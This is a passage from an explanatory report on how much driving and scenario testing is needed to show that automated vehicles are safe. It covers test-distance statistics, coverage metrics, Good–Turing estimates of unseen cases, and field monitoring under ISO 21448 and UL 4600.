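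For automatic emergency braking, Annex C derives A from traffic statistics. In an invented example, a country's vehicles cover 600 billion km a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions, or one per 3 million km. The system may therefore brake unnecessarily at most once in that distance. A safety factor of 2 tightens the limit to once per 6 million km, and showing this with 95% confidence requires driving 18 million km without unnecessary braking.

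### Why driving alone cannot prove a low death rate

The same formula gives impractical distances for deaths, which are much rarer than unnecessary braking, as Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation argued in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet of automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

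That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Showing that a fleet meets the EU's indicative figure, a rate below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving nonstop.

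A commercial fleet could cover the distance faster. If 3,800 robotaxis, roughly the number in Waymo's flood recall, each drove 200 km a day, they would cover 440 million km in about 19 months. But this would expose passengers and other road users to the risk before anyone had shown that it was acceptable.

Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the test distance without weakening the evidence. Using their own judgement, they rated ten methods, including requiring less confidence, on four criteria: whether engineers can quantify the saving, what could make the result invalid, what is still missing for practical use, and whether the method works without access to the system's internal design.

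### Splitting harm into steps

Most hazardous behaviour harms nobody, so a developer can count the behaviour instead of the harm. If A_H is the accepted rate of harm, the accepted rate of hazardous behaviour is

R_HB = A_H / [P(E | HB) · P(C | E) · P(S | C)].

Here P(E | HB) is the probability that the behaviour happens where it can do harm, such as in front of a following car. P(C | E) is the probability that the people involved then cannot control the situation, and P(S | C) is the probability that the result is severe enough to count.

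Suppose another car is following closely in 20% of unnecessary braking events, its driver fails to avoid a collision in half of those cases, and 10% of the collisions cause a serious injury. Then 1% of unnecessary braking events cause a serious injury (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01). If society accepts one serious injury per 100 million km, the system may brake unnecessarily once per million km. The required test distance falls from 300 million km to 3 million km.

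The equation is correct only if each probability applies to the situations left by the previous step. Engineers who multiply averages from ordinary driving assume that the steps are independent. This assumption fails if the behaviour is more common in dangerous surroundings, as with the misread signs at busy junctions, and the error grows if drivers there also have less chance to react. Suppose a fifth of all driving is in dense traffic, where a car is close behind 60% of the time and its driver would fail to avoid a collision 70% of the time. In light traffic, the figures are 10% and 30%. The averages over all driving are 20% and 38%, and multiplying them suggests that 7.6% of unnecessary braking events lead to a collision. But if 80% of these events happen in dense traffic, the share is about 34%. A criterion derived from the averages would permit 4.5 times as many collisions as intended.

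Putze and colleagues point out that an automated system also affects these probabilities, since its driving determines which situations it gets into. Emergency braking intervenes only briefly, but a system that drives all the time may keep a longer gap or choose a busier lane than the drivers in the statistics did. They also say that if several hazardous behaviours lead to the same kind of harm, their contributions must be added together. Otherwise, each of ten behaviours could use up the whole accepted risk. The JRC warns, however, that simply adding up residual risks is not a suitable way to judge them as a whole, because they arise in rare and unusual conditions.

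### Splitting the behaviour itself

Engineers can also separate how often a triggering condition occurs from how often the system fails when it does:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the trigger × P(failure | trigger).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 10,000 km, and the system is allowed to fail to react at most once per million km. It can then fail in at most 1 of every 100 such encounters. About 300 staged encounters without a failure would show this with 95% confidence. If recorded driving also establishes how often the encounters occur with 95% confidence, the combined confidence is at least 90%, because the chance that at least one of the two results is wrong is at most 5% + 5% = 10%.

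In this example, a few weeks on a test track could replace 3 million km of driving. But the staged encounters must resemble the real ones, and the method works only for triggers engineers already know about. If nobody has thought to stage an encounter with the person in yellow rainwear, the tests provide no evidence about it.

For emergency braking, researchers have instead used the software's wrong predictions of a collision as the trigger. These happen more often than wrong braking, because later checks reject many of them, so their rate can be estimated reliably sooner. But engineers also need the probability that a wrong prediction leads to braking, and estimating that takes a lot of data. Betschinske and colleagues report that one proposal uses recordings from older vehicles, which is valid only if the new system makes similar mistakes.

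### Credit for redundancy

Redundancy can shorten testing far more if two independent parts of a system must both fail before anything dangerous happens. Suppose a vehicle is allowed to miss a pedestrian in at most 1 of 100 million encounters. Testing the complete vehicle would take about 300 million encounters without a miss. If a camera channel and a lidar channel can each detect the pedestrian alone, and their misses are independent, each channel is allowed to miss 1 in 10,000 and needs only about 30,000 test encounters.

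A small amount of dependence removes the benefit. If 1% of the camera's misses are also lidar misses, both channels fail in one encounter in a million, which is 100 times the limit. Fog alone could cause this because it weakens both sensors.

Driving data cannot easily show that camera and lidar misses are independent. The calculation requires that no more than 1 in 10,000 camera misses is also a lidar miss. To show this directly, engineers would have to collect about 30,000 camera misses and find no lidar miss among them. At one camera miss per 10,000 encounters, that takes 300 million encounters, as many as testing the complete vehicle would take. The claim of independence therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as an analysis of the sensors' physics, separate training data for each channel and deliberate tests in fog.

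Some statistical models allow for dependence between sensor errors. The beta-binomial model, for example, lets the error probability vary from situation to situation, so sensors tend to fail together in difficult ones. An engineer still has to estimate how strong this tendency is. The JRC accepts redundancy arguments as one way to show compliance with the EU regulation, if the system's architecture makes a degree of independence credible. Betschinske and colleagues note that a fully independent second channel for something as complex as emergency braking is usually too expensive, so the argument mostly applies to individual functions.

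### Other ways to read the same data

In the basic test, the team must start over if more events occur than the test allows. A sequential test avoids this by comparing two hypotheses as the data arrive. Suppose the hypotheses are an unacceptable rate of one event per million km and a good rate of one per 10 million km. Engineers accept roughly a 5% chance of passing the bad system and a 20% chance of rejecting the good one. Under the method Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the system passes after 3.1 million km with no events, 5.6 million km with one or 8.2 million km with two. It fails if the first event comes before 0.83 million km or the second before 3.4 million km.

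The minimum distance needed to pass is therefore slightly longer than in the basic test, but the distance already driven still counts after a single event. Betschinske and colleagues calculated that, at α = 0.01, a test with a shorter minimum distance than the basic test and the same protection against passing a bad system would have to reject a good system about 92% of the time. They also criticise an earlier proposal that obtained shorter distances by comparing a barely acceptable system with a worse one, because that test does not guarantee that unacceptable systems will usually fail.

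Bayesian statistics gives the probability that a system which has passed the test is good, whereas the basic test only limits how often a bad system passes. Suppose 90 of 100 candidate systems are bad, with an event rate exactly at the limit, and the other ten are good, with one event per 10 million km. On average, 4.5 of the bad systems and 7.4 of the good ones would pass the 3.0 million km test, so 38% of the systems that passed would be bad.

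A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what engineers believe about the event rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If all rates are considered equally plausible beforehand, the required distance is again 3.0 million km. The formula in ISO 21448 comes from a Bayesian paper. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and reduces the distance to 1.9 million km. Changing the prior does not change the vehicle or the road, so Betschinske and colleagues are right that the choice of prior does not by itself justify less testing.

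A Bayesian prior that includes experience with an earlier vehicle could legitimately reduce the test distance needed. But there is no generally accepted way to include it, and small software changes can make that experience misleading.

### Estimating crashes from near misses

Extreme value analysis uses the severity of near misses to estimate how often crashes would occur, much as engineers use records of ordinary floods to estimate the height of a rare one. They choose a measure of danger, such as the deceleration needed to avoid a collision, and keep only the cases above a high threshold u. Under certain conditions, the probability that such a case exceeds the threshold by more than y is approximately

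P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes how widely the severe cases are spread and ξ how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the expression becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose test cars need to brake harder than 3 m/s² on 100 occasions in 100,000 km, and crash if they need to brake harder than 9 m/s². With σ = 0.6 m/s², the estimate depends on ξ as follows.

| Tail parameter ξ | Estimated crash rate |
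|---|---|
| −0.1 | None |
| 0 | One per 22 million km |
| 0.1 | One per million km |

With only 100 cases, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is barely small enough to tell these three answers apart. More driving would narrow the range, but the result can also change with the measure of danger and the threshold that engineers choose.

Betschinske and colleagues regard the method as very promising. They report that Åsljung and colleagues applied it to recorded driving, obtained crash rates consistent with traffic statistics, and needed far less driving distance than a hypothesis test. But the results depended heavily on the measure of danger used.

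Near misses can predict crashes only if both have the same causes, and better statistics cannot remove this limit. A driver who usually brakes a little late will have many near misses and an occasional crash. But a camera that fails to detect a white lorry against a bright sky may produce no near misses before the car hits the lorry at full speed.

### Replacing road tests

The remaining three approaches change the source of the data. Test drivers can concentrate on difficult roads, which should produce hazardous events sooner, but they would then have to correct for the unusual routes. In principle, they could use the reweighting that simulation engineers use for rare crashes. However, Betschinske and colleagues found no published example of this for road tests, and describing a whole route statistically would take a great many variables. Leaving out roads where the system is certain to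 be inactive is much easier to justify.

Companies also routinely replay recorded sensor data through new software, but a new camera or a different mounting position changes what the sensors would have recorded. In 2021, a company announced a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have detected, but Betschinske and colleagues could find no published details about it.

Scenario-based testing evaluates the system in a set of scenarios instead of over a driving distance. To estimate a crash rate, engineers multiply how often each scenario occurs by how often the system fails in it, then add up the results. The estimate leaves out any scenario missing from the set. Engineers must also assume that a system that passes at two neighbouring values of a parameter will pass between them, but researchers have found cases where this is false.

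Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace road testing. Sequential testing and splitting harm into steps are ready to use if engineers can support the assumptions, but replaying old data for new sensors still needs a proven method. Even scenario-based testing, which they expect to become central, needs road data to show which scenarios occur and how often.

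### What the calculation assumes

Testing over 3.0 million km is weak evidence of safety if the test routes differ from the roads where customers will drive. Suppose a system produces one hazardous event per 10 million km in ordinary weather but one per 10,000 km in snow. If snow makes up 2% of customers' driving, the system averages one event per 480,000 km, about twice the accepted rate of one per million. It would pass a 3.0 million km test without snow 74% of the time.

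The Poisson calculation also assumes that events are independent. Waymo's experience with closed lanes suggests they are not, since seven vehicles drove into construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May 2026. Suppose events always come in groups of seven, while the average rate stays at one per million km. The groups are then 7 million km apart on average, and the chance of seeing no events in 3.0 million km rises from 5% to 65%. Driving more test cars on the same roads in the same week therefore adds less evidence than the same distance would if events were independent.

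The test results also apply only while traffic stays much as it was during the test. If e-scooters arrive in a city afterwards, or the road authority introduces a new kind of lane marking, the distance already driven doesn't show how the system handles them.

### What a software update does to the evidence

The calculation applies to the tested version of the system. Strictly, any change that could affect driving resets the distance to zero. Fifty test cars that each cover 500 km a day need four months to drive 3.0 million km, so a developer that updates its software every month would never finish the test.

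A large fleet can cover more distance, but still not enough to assess the rarest events. The 3,800 robotaxis in the earlier example would cover about 23 million km in a month. If no event occurred, that would show with 95% confidence that the new version has fewer than one event per 7.6 million km. This is useful for assessing unnecessary braking, but the distance required for deaths is almost 20 times as long.

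Developers can keep some of the old evidence if they can show that the update leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged. A new screen menu should not affect how the car detects pedestrians, but retraining a neural network to improve its detection of road signs can also alter its response to people. Engineers can replay earlier drives through the new version and examine every difference, and the JRC includes replaying complete trips among its accepted methods. However, if the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, the driver behind in the recording will not brake in response, so engineers need a simulation to estimate what would have happened next.

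The EU regulation requires manufacturers to identify the software covered by each approval. The vehicle's records must also show which version was running when the vehicle detected a collision, so investigators can match each crash to the right software. But the regulation's section on updates does not specify how many kilometres a new version must drive, or how much of the old version's driving record still counts.

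## Can a list of edge cases be shown to be complete?

A developer can show that engineers tested every case on a list, and that the list covers every category in a stated taxonomy. Nobody can show in the same way that the list contains every hazardous situation on the road, because nobody has described the situations that are missing. Developers can use recorded driving to put an upper limit on how common a missing category could be, but only under assumptions that often don't hold in real traffic.

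### Three claims about a list

| Claim | Evidence for it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have tested every listed case | Test records that link each case to a result | The list is too short |
| The list covers a stated taxonomy | A count showing at least one case in every category | The taxonomy has no category for roadworks |
| Nothing hazardous lies outside the list | Independent driving data that keep producing nothing new | The data come from roads or months without the hazard |

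If a car passes 500 motorway cases that cover every combination of road type, weather and manoeuvre in the developer's taxonomy, the developer can truthfully report 100% coverage. But if the taxonomy has no entry for police officers, the car may still try to pass patrol cars that are holding traffic back, as a Waymo vehicle did on Interstate 280.

*Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness. Coverage is the extent to which a set of scenarios represents an ODD or another defined set. Completeness is a yes-or-no property of a way of dividing up traffic, which is sufficiently complete for a given use if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. A coverage score of 100% therefore does not show that the division is complete.

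### What a coverage score measures

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, worked with highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They sorted the traffic into ten categories, such as a cut-in or an overtaking manoeuvre. They also attached 18 tags for the surrounding vehicles, such as whether each was a car or a lorry, where it was and whether it was braking. Their tag-based score is

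coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × 18 × 10),

where N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is the number the engineer wants for each of the 180 combinations. Taking the smaller of n and N stops a common combination from making up for a rare one.

The score was 100% for n = 10. The rarest combination had 12 scenarios, so the score falls once n exceeds 12, to about 97% at n = 100 based on the published counts. But none of the 18 tags concerns weather, light or roadworks, so the score does not measure how well the recordings cover those conditions.

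Another of their scores, the share of recorded time that falls into at least one category, was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, the car had no neighbours or none that fitted the ten descriptions. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the score to 100% without any new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues themselves warn that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would always achieve full coverage.

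Their other two scores are harder to raise with a catch-all category. One is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario, and the other also measures whether they do so for the whole time they are nearby. The share was 100% only for vehicles in the same lane, within 10 m ahead. It fell sharply when vehicles in neighbouring lanes or behind were included, because few of the ten categories involve them. Engineers can use a low score of this kind to see which categories to add.

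The same driving data can score near the bottom or the top of the scale, depending on the choice of features. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) measured the same 113,767 short segments of simulated town driving against several sets of features.

| Features counted | Share of possible combinations observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
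| Weather, light and traffic density | 97% |
| Moving vehicles and people | 72% |
| Roads, signs and moving objects together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

With all features included, 3,702 combinations never appeared. Some of them may be impossible, because Schallau and colleagues counted every combination that their feature tree allows, without checking whether it could happen. The list was too long to read, so they looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found five, including overtaking at a red light. They had left out temporary changes to the road, such as closed lanes, because the simulator contained none, so even a score of 100% in the last row would not have covered them.

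Labelling mistakes can also inflate a score. Yildiz and colleagues' small network was wrong about a fifth of the time when it flagged a conflict with a turning vehicle. If a conflict never occurred in 90,000 scenes, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 90 apparent examples of it, and under a simple count that conflict would qualify as covered.

### Collecting every category once

The coupon collector's problem is to work out how many packets someone needs to complete a set, such as a set of football stickers. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) applies this problem to driving, with each recorded scenario as a packet and each scenario category as a sticker.

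The number of samples needed to find a rare category follows the same formula as a test distance without events. If the category makes up a fraction p of all scenarios, finding it with 95% confidence takes −ln(0.05) / p, or about 3 / p, independent samples, and 99% confidence takes about 4.6 / p. For a category that accounts for one scenario in 10,000, that is about 30,000 samples at 95% confidence.

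A collector knows how many stickers exist, but an engineer does not know how many categories do. Hauer and colleagues deal with this by inventing one:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into the known categories and calculate how frequent each is.
2. Add a hypothetical undiscovered category with a chosen frequency p, and scale the others down so that the total is still 1.
3. Simulate random draws until every category, including the invented one, has appeared, and repeat this many times.
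4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95% or 99% of the simulations.
5. If the real collection is larger than this and has produced nothing new, stop collecting.

One published example has 45 motorway categories and 50,000 recorded scenarios. At 99% confidence, the number of scenarios required in the simulation is 46,561 for p = 0.0001, so the collection is large enough. For p = 0.00001 it is 512,982, so more scenarios must be recorded. The formula gives about 460,000 for this second case, so the published figure looks roughly a tenth too high. Three of the four sets of frequencies in the experiments were invented, and the other came from earlier work on US driving data.

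They conclude from the example that, with 99% probability, no new category exists at a frequency of 0.0001 or more. This is slightly too strong, because the calculation shows only that if such a category existed, the recordings would have had at least a 99% chance of containing it. It doesn't show how likely the category was to exist in the first place, and the same limit applies to the calculation for unsafe systems that pass a road test.

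Adding only one hypothetical category also makes the result too optimistic. Suppose 100 undiscovered categories each have a frequency of 0.0001. After 30,000 samples, each has a 5% chance of still being missing, so about five will be missing. Finding all 100 with 95% probability takes about 76,000 samples.

### What the motorway data required

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to real traffic, again from highD. Each scenario was a three-second clip with the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. A neural network generated the categories and sorted 9,841 clips into them three times, using 64, 128 and 253 categories. The table shows how many scenarios were needed for 95% confidence for each set of categories.

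| Frequency p of the undiscovered category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 0.0001 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 0.00001 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

Finer categories needed more data in the first two rows but not in the last. The formula may explain this. A category that contains just one of the 9,841 clips has a frequency of about 0.0001, so it takes nearly 30,000 samples to be reasonably sure of seeing it again, which is almost exactly the figure for 128 categories in the first row. When the hypothetical category is ten times rarer than this one-clip category, it takes so long to appear that all the others have usually appeared by then.

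Roßberg and colleagues say this contradicts the 2019 experiments, in which the number of categories hardly mattered. The two results are consistent if the rarest category, known or hypothetical, determines how much data is needed. One of the four 2019 examples, which had 15 very rare categories, already fit this pattern. It needed 46,007 samples at p = 0.001, while the other three needed about 3,000.

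They also warn that their figures are approximations. Their precision target required trillions of simulation runs, but they did only 100,000. This probably made little difference, as the last row is within about 1% of the 299,573 that the formula gives. The target seems to have required so many runs because it allowed an error of only 0.01 of a scenario in the average, whereas Hauer and colleagues had allowed 1% of the average.

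The data limit the result more. The researchers balanced the clips so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping were about equally common. This helps the network learn, but it means p is not a frequency on the road. And 9,841 clips are enough for only one of the table's nine cells, the one with 64 categories and p = 0.001.

Even the strictest row covers events that are fairly common in safety terms. If the clips ran back to back, a category with a frequency of 0.00001 would occur about once in 83 hours of driving, and 300,000 clips would last 250 hours. By the same calculation, testing for a situation that a car meets once in 10,000 hours would require 36 million independent clips.

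Using fewer categories reduces the amount of data but groups dissimilar scenes together. With 253 categories instead of 64, the network reproduced unfamiliar clips more accurately, and clips in the same category more often led to the same manoeuvre. But its predictions of lane changes did not improve, and Roßberg and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has a reliable measure for choosing the right number of categories.

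### Estimating the unseen from what appeared once

The coupon-collector method requires a guess at p. An older method needs no such guess. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. If f₁ categories have appeared exactly once among n scenarios, then

P(the next scenario belongs to a new category) ≈ f₁ / n.

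This is because a scenario picked at random from the collection has a probability of f₁ / n of being the only one in its category. The next scenario to arrive is compared with n scenarios instead of n − 1, so the probability that its category is new is almost the same.

If 200 categories each appeared exactly once in a million scenarios, the chance that the next scenario belongs to a new category is 200 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 5,000. Another million scenarios from the same traffic would include about 200 in categories that were absent from the first million.

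Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes as the total probability of everything outside the sample. A missing mass of 1 in 5,000 could consist of 200 categories that each occur once in a million scenarios, or of 200,000 that each occur once in a billion. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* notes that existing error bounds apply to this total, not to any single missing event.

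Ecologists often use the method to help estimate how many species a survey has missed, but *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) observes that few people have connected it to the risk of deploying machine learning. The paper extends the estimate to situations that are in the data but have too few examples. This makes sense for a vehicle, because after one recording of a person in yellow rainwear, the rainwear no longer counts as unseen, even though the software is no better at detecting it.

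### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Whether testing can fix the problem depends on how many categories make up the missing mass. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000. In each, engineers drive a billion miles and then fix every kind they have met. The table adds figures that follow from Koopman's assumptions.

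| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that engineers find and fix | All 100, with a probability of 99.5% | About 1,000, or 1% |
| Kinds that appear exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Surprises after the repairs | Probably none | One every 1.01 million miles |

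After the same billion miles and the same number of incidents, ten times as many repairs make the second vehicle only 1% safer. Even that is an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that every repair works and causes no new problem.

Developers can tell these two cases apart after 100 million miles, well before they reach a billion. By then they would have met about 100 surprises in either case. If there were 100 kinds of surprise in total, about 37 would have appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be about 37%. If there were 100,000 kinds, nearly all 100 surprises would be of kinds seen only once, and the estimate would be close to 100%. A company could publish this estimate without revealing what the surprises were.

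Real roads probably lie between the two, and Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. Zhao and colleagues cite a discouraging precedent from software, a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

The number of kinds also depends on how much one repair can fix. A yellow coat, an orange cape and a pink umbrella are three kinds of surprise if engineers add photographs of each to the training data, but only one if a single change teaches the software to recognise people whatever they are wearing or carrying. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) similarly suggests generalising from observed road data to whole classes of unusual situations. Mobileye has the same aim when it looks for the weakness behind individual failures.

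### Arguing that nothing is missing

Glasmacher and colleagues respond to this gap by splitting the claim that a scenario catalogue is complete into smaller claims. For each, they state a counter-hypothesis and look for evidence to confirm or refute it. For example, one smaller claim might be that the catalogue describes every basic relation between the car and one other road user, such as following or crossing. The counter-hypothesis is that traffic contains a relation the catalogue lacks.

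Some evidence of completeness comes from knowledge of the system. Radar cannot detect colour, so a catalogue for a function that uses only radar can leave out the colour of clothing. Other evidence comes from recordings. One trial applied classification rules to 13,499 recorded paths of road users at four urban intersections. This yielded 59,253 basic scenarios and left no second of the recordings unclassified. Each rule had to define its category by what it includes, because a division into "vehicles" and "non-vehicles" would classify anything and could push a time-based score to 100%.

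The trial rested on the assumption that the system reacts only to the movements of others, and it left out perception, so even a sound argument does not cover the yellow coat. Glasmacher and colleagues also concede that argument alone cannot identify unforeseen scenarios, and that doing so requires outside evidence such as driving data.

ISO 34502 bases its structure on the driving task, grouping hazards by whether they disturb perception, the response to traffic or control of the vehicle. It is hard to think of a danger that would act through none of these. Gaps are more likely at the more detailed levels, such as in a list of everything that could disturb a camera. The French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and transport takes a related view (DGITM, 2023). It treats scenario generation as helping to make the safety demonstration complete, and leaves aside the probabilities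 of scenarios.

Unlike recordings, structured arguments can include a plausible combination of conditions before anyone has encountered it. A reviewer can also see exactly where to object.

### Arguing only about the remaining risk

Others think that completeness is the wrong goal. Koopman, Kane and Black write in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that it is unclear whether anyone can ever show that all edge cases have been identified. Mathematical proof might help, but its assumptions may have edge cases of their own. Koopman has since said that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, and that developers need to catch enough of them for people to accept the rest. He thinks robotaxis have not reached that point and may need another decade, if they reach it at all.

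Zhao and colleagues reach a similar position from statistics. They point out that full coverage shows which parts of the range of scenarios engineers have tested, but does not give the probability of a crash. In their comparison, if a fault affects only one of n categories and engineers divide their tests evenly, testing by category is more likely than random driving to find the fault when that category makes up less than 1/n of real driving, or less than 1% with 100 categories. This is a good reason to test rare categories deliberately, but the model assumes that the categories cover the whole ODD. If a fault lies outside all of them, tests drawn from the list cannot find it, though random driving might.

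These positions overlap, because someone who argues only about remaining risk still needs both a list to know what to fix and a statistical limit on what the list has missed. Their supporters disagree about what a good list entitles a developer to claim.

### Samples that are not independent

Both the 3/p rule and the Good–Turing estimate assume that each scenario is an independent draw. Suppose a car records a sofa on the motorway for 15 seconds, and software cuts the recording into three-second clips. The sofa now appears five times and no longer counts towards f₁, so the data look more complete than if it had been counted once.

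Researchers often multiply their samples in a similar way. De Gelder and colleagues treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the automated car, so one cut-in could appear from several points of view. Schallau and colleagues did the same with 100 five-minute simulations, turning about eight hours of traffic into 1,104 hours of driving data. This is a sensible way to find more combinations, but the larger figure would be the wrong sample size for a confidence calculation.

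*Forking* (2026) compared Good–Turing estimates with the measured rate at which new continuations followed short sequences of text. The estimates were between 6% and 14% too low, perhaps partly because natural text, like traffic, does not consist of independent draws. The error could be much larger for driving data, because a storm affects every vehicle in a city at once. Koopman, Kane and Black add other shared causes, including clock changes and Halloween costumes.

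Engineers can count days or storms instead of clips, but this makes the sample much smaller. If a million clips come from 200 days, n is closer to 200 than to a million for hazards that depend on the day's weather. By the 3/p rule, a kind of weather that occurs on fewer than 1.5% of days, or about five days a year, could be missing from the clips.

A structured argument depends less on sampling because its categories come from reasoning. Checking those categories against data still depends on sampling, and four intersections are a small sample of a country's roads. A claim about remaining risk also depends on sampling if it is based on test distance, as the clusters of Waymo vehicles in closed lanes showed.

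### Categories that somebody chose

Merging rare categories into common ones reduces f₁ and therefore the estimate of what is missing. With one category for all driving, the estimate is zero. This can happen without any dishonesty. The network of Roßberg and colleagues assigns each clip to the nearest existing category, so a clip of a sofa on the road would join the group it most resembled instead of being counted as new. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that changing the similarity measure can change the number of categories that automatic sorting produces.

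The right categories for counting are those in which the vehicle responds the same way to every case, and engineers can learn these only by testing the vehicle. A catalogue based on vehicle movements would group a stop sign on a post with one held by a road worker, even though the vehicle may respond to them differently. Structured arguments handle this problem best, because whoever writes one must explain in writing why a distinction does not matter. Counting hazardous events per kilometre requires no categories, which is a strong reason to argue from remaining risk.

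### How dangerous the unseen part is

A limit on how often new scenarios occur does not limit the harm they do. The usual scenario-based estimate of the failure rate, which Zhao and colleagues also use, adds up the listed categories. With a separate term for everything outside the list, it becomes

θ = Σ pᵢθᵢ + p₀θ₀,

where pᵢ and θᵢ are the frequency and failure probability of each listed category, and p₀ and θ₀ are those of the unlisted scenarios together.

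Good–Turing estimates p₀, such as the 1 in 5,000 above, but not θ₀, the failure rate in unlisted scenarios. If society accepts one failure in 100 million scenarios, the vehicle may fail in at most 1 of every 20,000 unlisted scenarios, even if it handles the listed ones perfectly. Engineers cannot stage unlisted scenarios to measure this rate, because they do not know what those scenarios are. Results from listed scenarios may not apply to unlisted ones, because the designers prepared the vehicle for the listed ones.

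Engineers can use recordings to check whether a vehicle coped each time it met a category for the first time. A record of 60,000 first encounters without a failure would support an upper limit of 1 in 20,000 on the chance of failure in such an encounter, with 95% confidence, provided that future first encounters resemble past ones. At 200 first encounters per million scenarios, collecting that many would take at least 300 million scenarios, and more as new categories became scarcer. Engineers cannot get θ₀ from a structured argument either, and can only use one to argue that p₀ is small.

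### Roads that keep changing

All of these estimates describe only recorded traffic. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. De Gelder and colleagues similarly distinguish the ODD from the conditions a system meets in service, and leave measuring how well one covers the other to future research.

Changes over time can invalidate these estimates just as they can invalidate a test distance, a problem Koopman raises in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Engineers can update a structured argument faster than a statistical estimate, because they can add a new kind of scooter to a catalogue the day it goes on sale. But someone has to notice the scooter first, and any earlier claim that the catalogue was complete no longer holds.

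Koopman's examples of local knowledge include the chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces and the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turns left across oncoming traffic just as the light turns green. A company that expands to Pittsburgh can reuse its list of categories, but its estimate of how much the list leaves out applies only to the cities where it did the counting.

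## What happens when a vehicle in service meets a case nobody listed?

A vehicle that meets an unlisted case has only the defences its designers built in. It may detect that something is unfamiliar and slow down, stop or ask a person for help. Otherwise, it drives on as if the situation were ordinary. The company then has to notice what happened, judge whether it could happen again and change the system if necessary. ISO 21448 and an American standard, UL 4600, set out how to do this.

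### What ISO 21448 requires after release

In the field monitoring that clause 13 requires, engineers watch for crashes, hazardous behaviour that harmed nobody, triggering conditions that the analysis missed, and changes that undermine earlier assumptions, such as a new traffic law.

For each issue, engineers ask whether it could cause harm, how often it is likely to occur across the fleet and whether the residual risk still meets the acceptance criterion. If it doesn't, the developer has to reduce the risk. A restriction on where or when the vehicles drive can take effect within hours. A design change takes longer, because engineers have to repeat the affected analysis and tests and revise the argument for release, and the vehicles may still be carrying passengers during that time.

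Monitoring depends on a record of the event. The usual triggers for saving data may miss a robotaxi that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus. In Austin, Texas, much of the evidence of such cases came from cameras on the buses.

### Indicators that test the safety argument

UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, first appeared in 2020 and covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence. It also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the evidence no longer supports that claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

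The thresholds below are invented.

| Claim | Indicator and threshold |
|---|---|
| The vehicle stays stopped for a school bus with its signals on | Early departures: at most 1 per 10,000 encounters |
| Dense fog is rare where the fleet operates | Driving time in dense fog: at most 1% |
| Remote assistants answer correctly | Wrong answers found in audits: at most 1 per 1,000 |
| A vehicle that needs help gets it quickly | Requests that wait more than 30 seconds: at most 1% |

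The fog indicator measures the vehicle's surroundings rather than how it drives. If fog is three times as common as the engineers assumed, their risk estimate is wrong even if every vehicle has handled it safely so far.

An SPI can refute a claim much faster than driving can support it. Suppose a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week. At the threshold in the first row, it would average 0.2 early departures a week, with about a 0.1% chance of three or more in one week. Three departures in the first week would therefore be strong evidence against the claim. Supporting the claim with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 encounters without a departure, or 15 weeks.

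However, an indicator can test only claims that somebody has written down. A company can partly make up for this by tracking the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that its next incident will be of a new kind.

### Defences on the road

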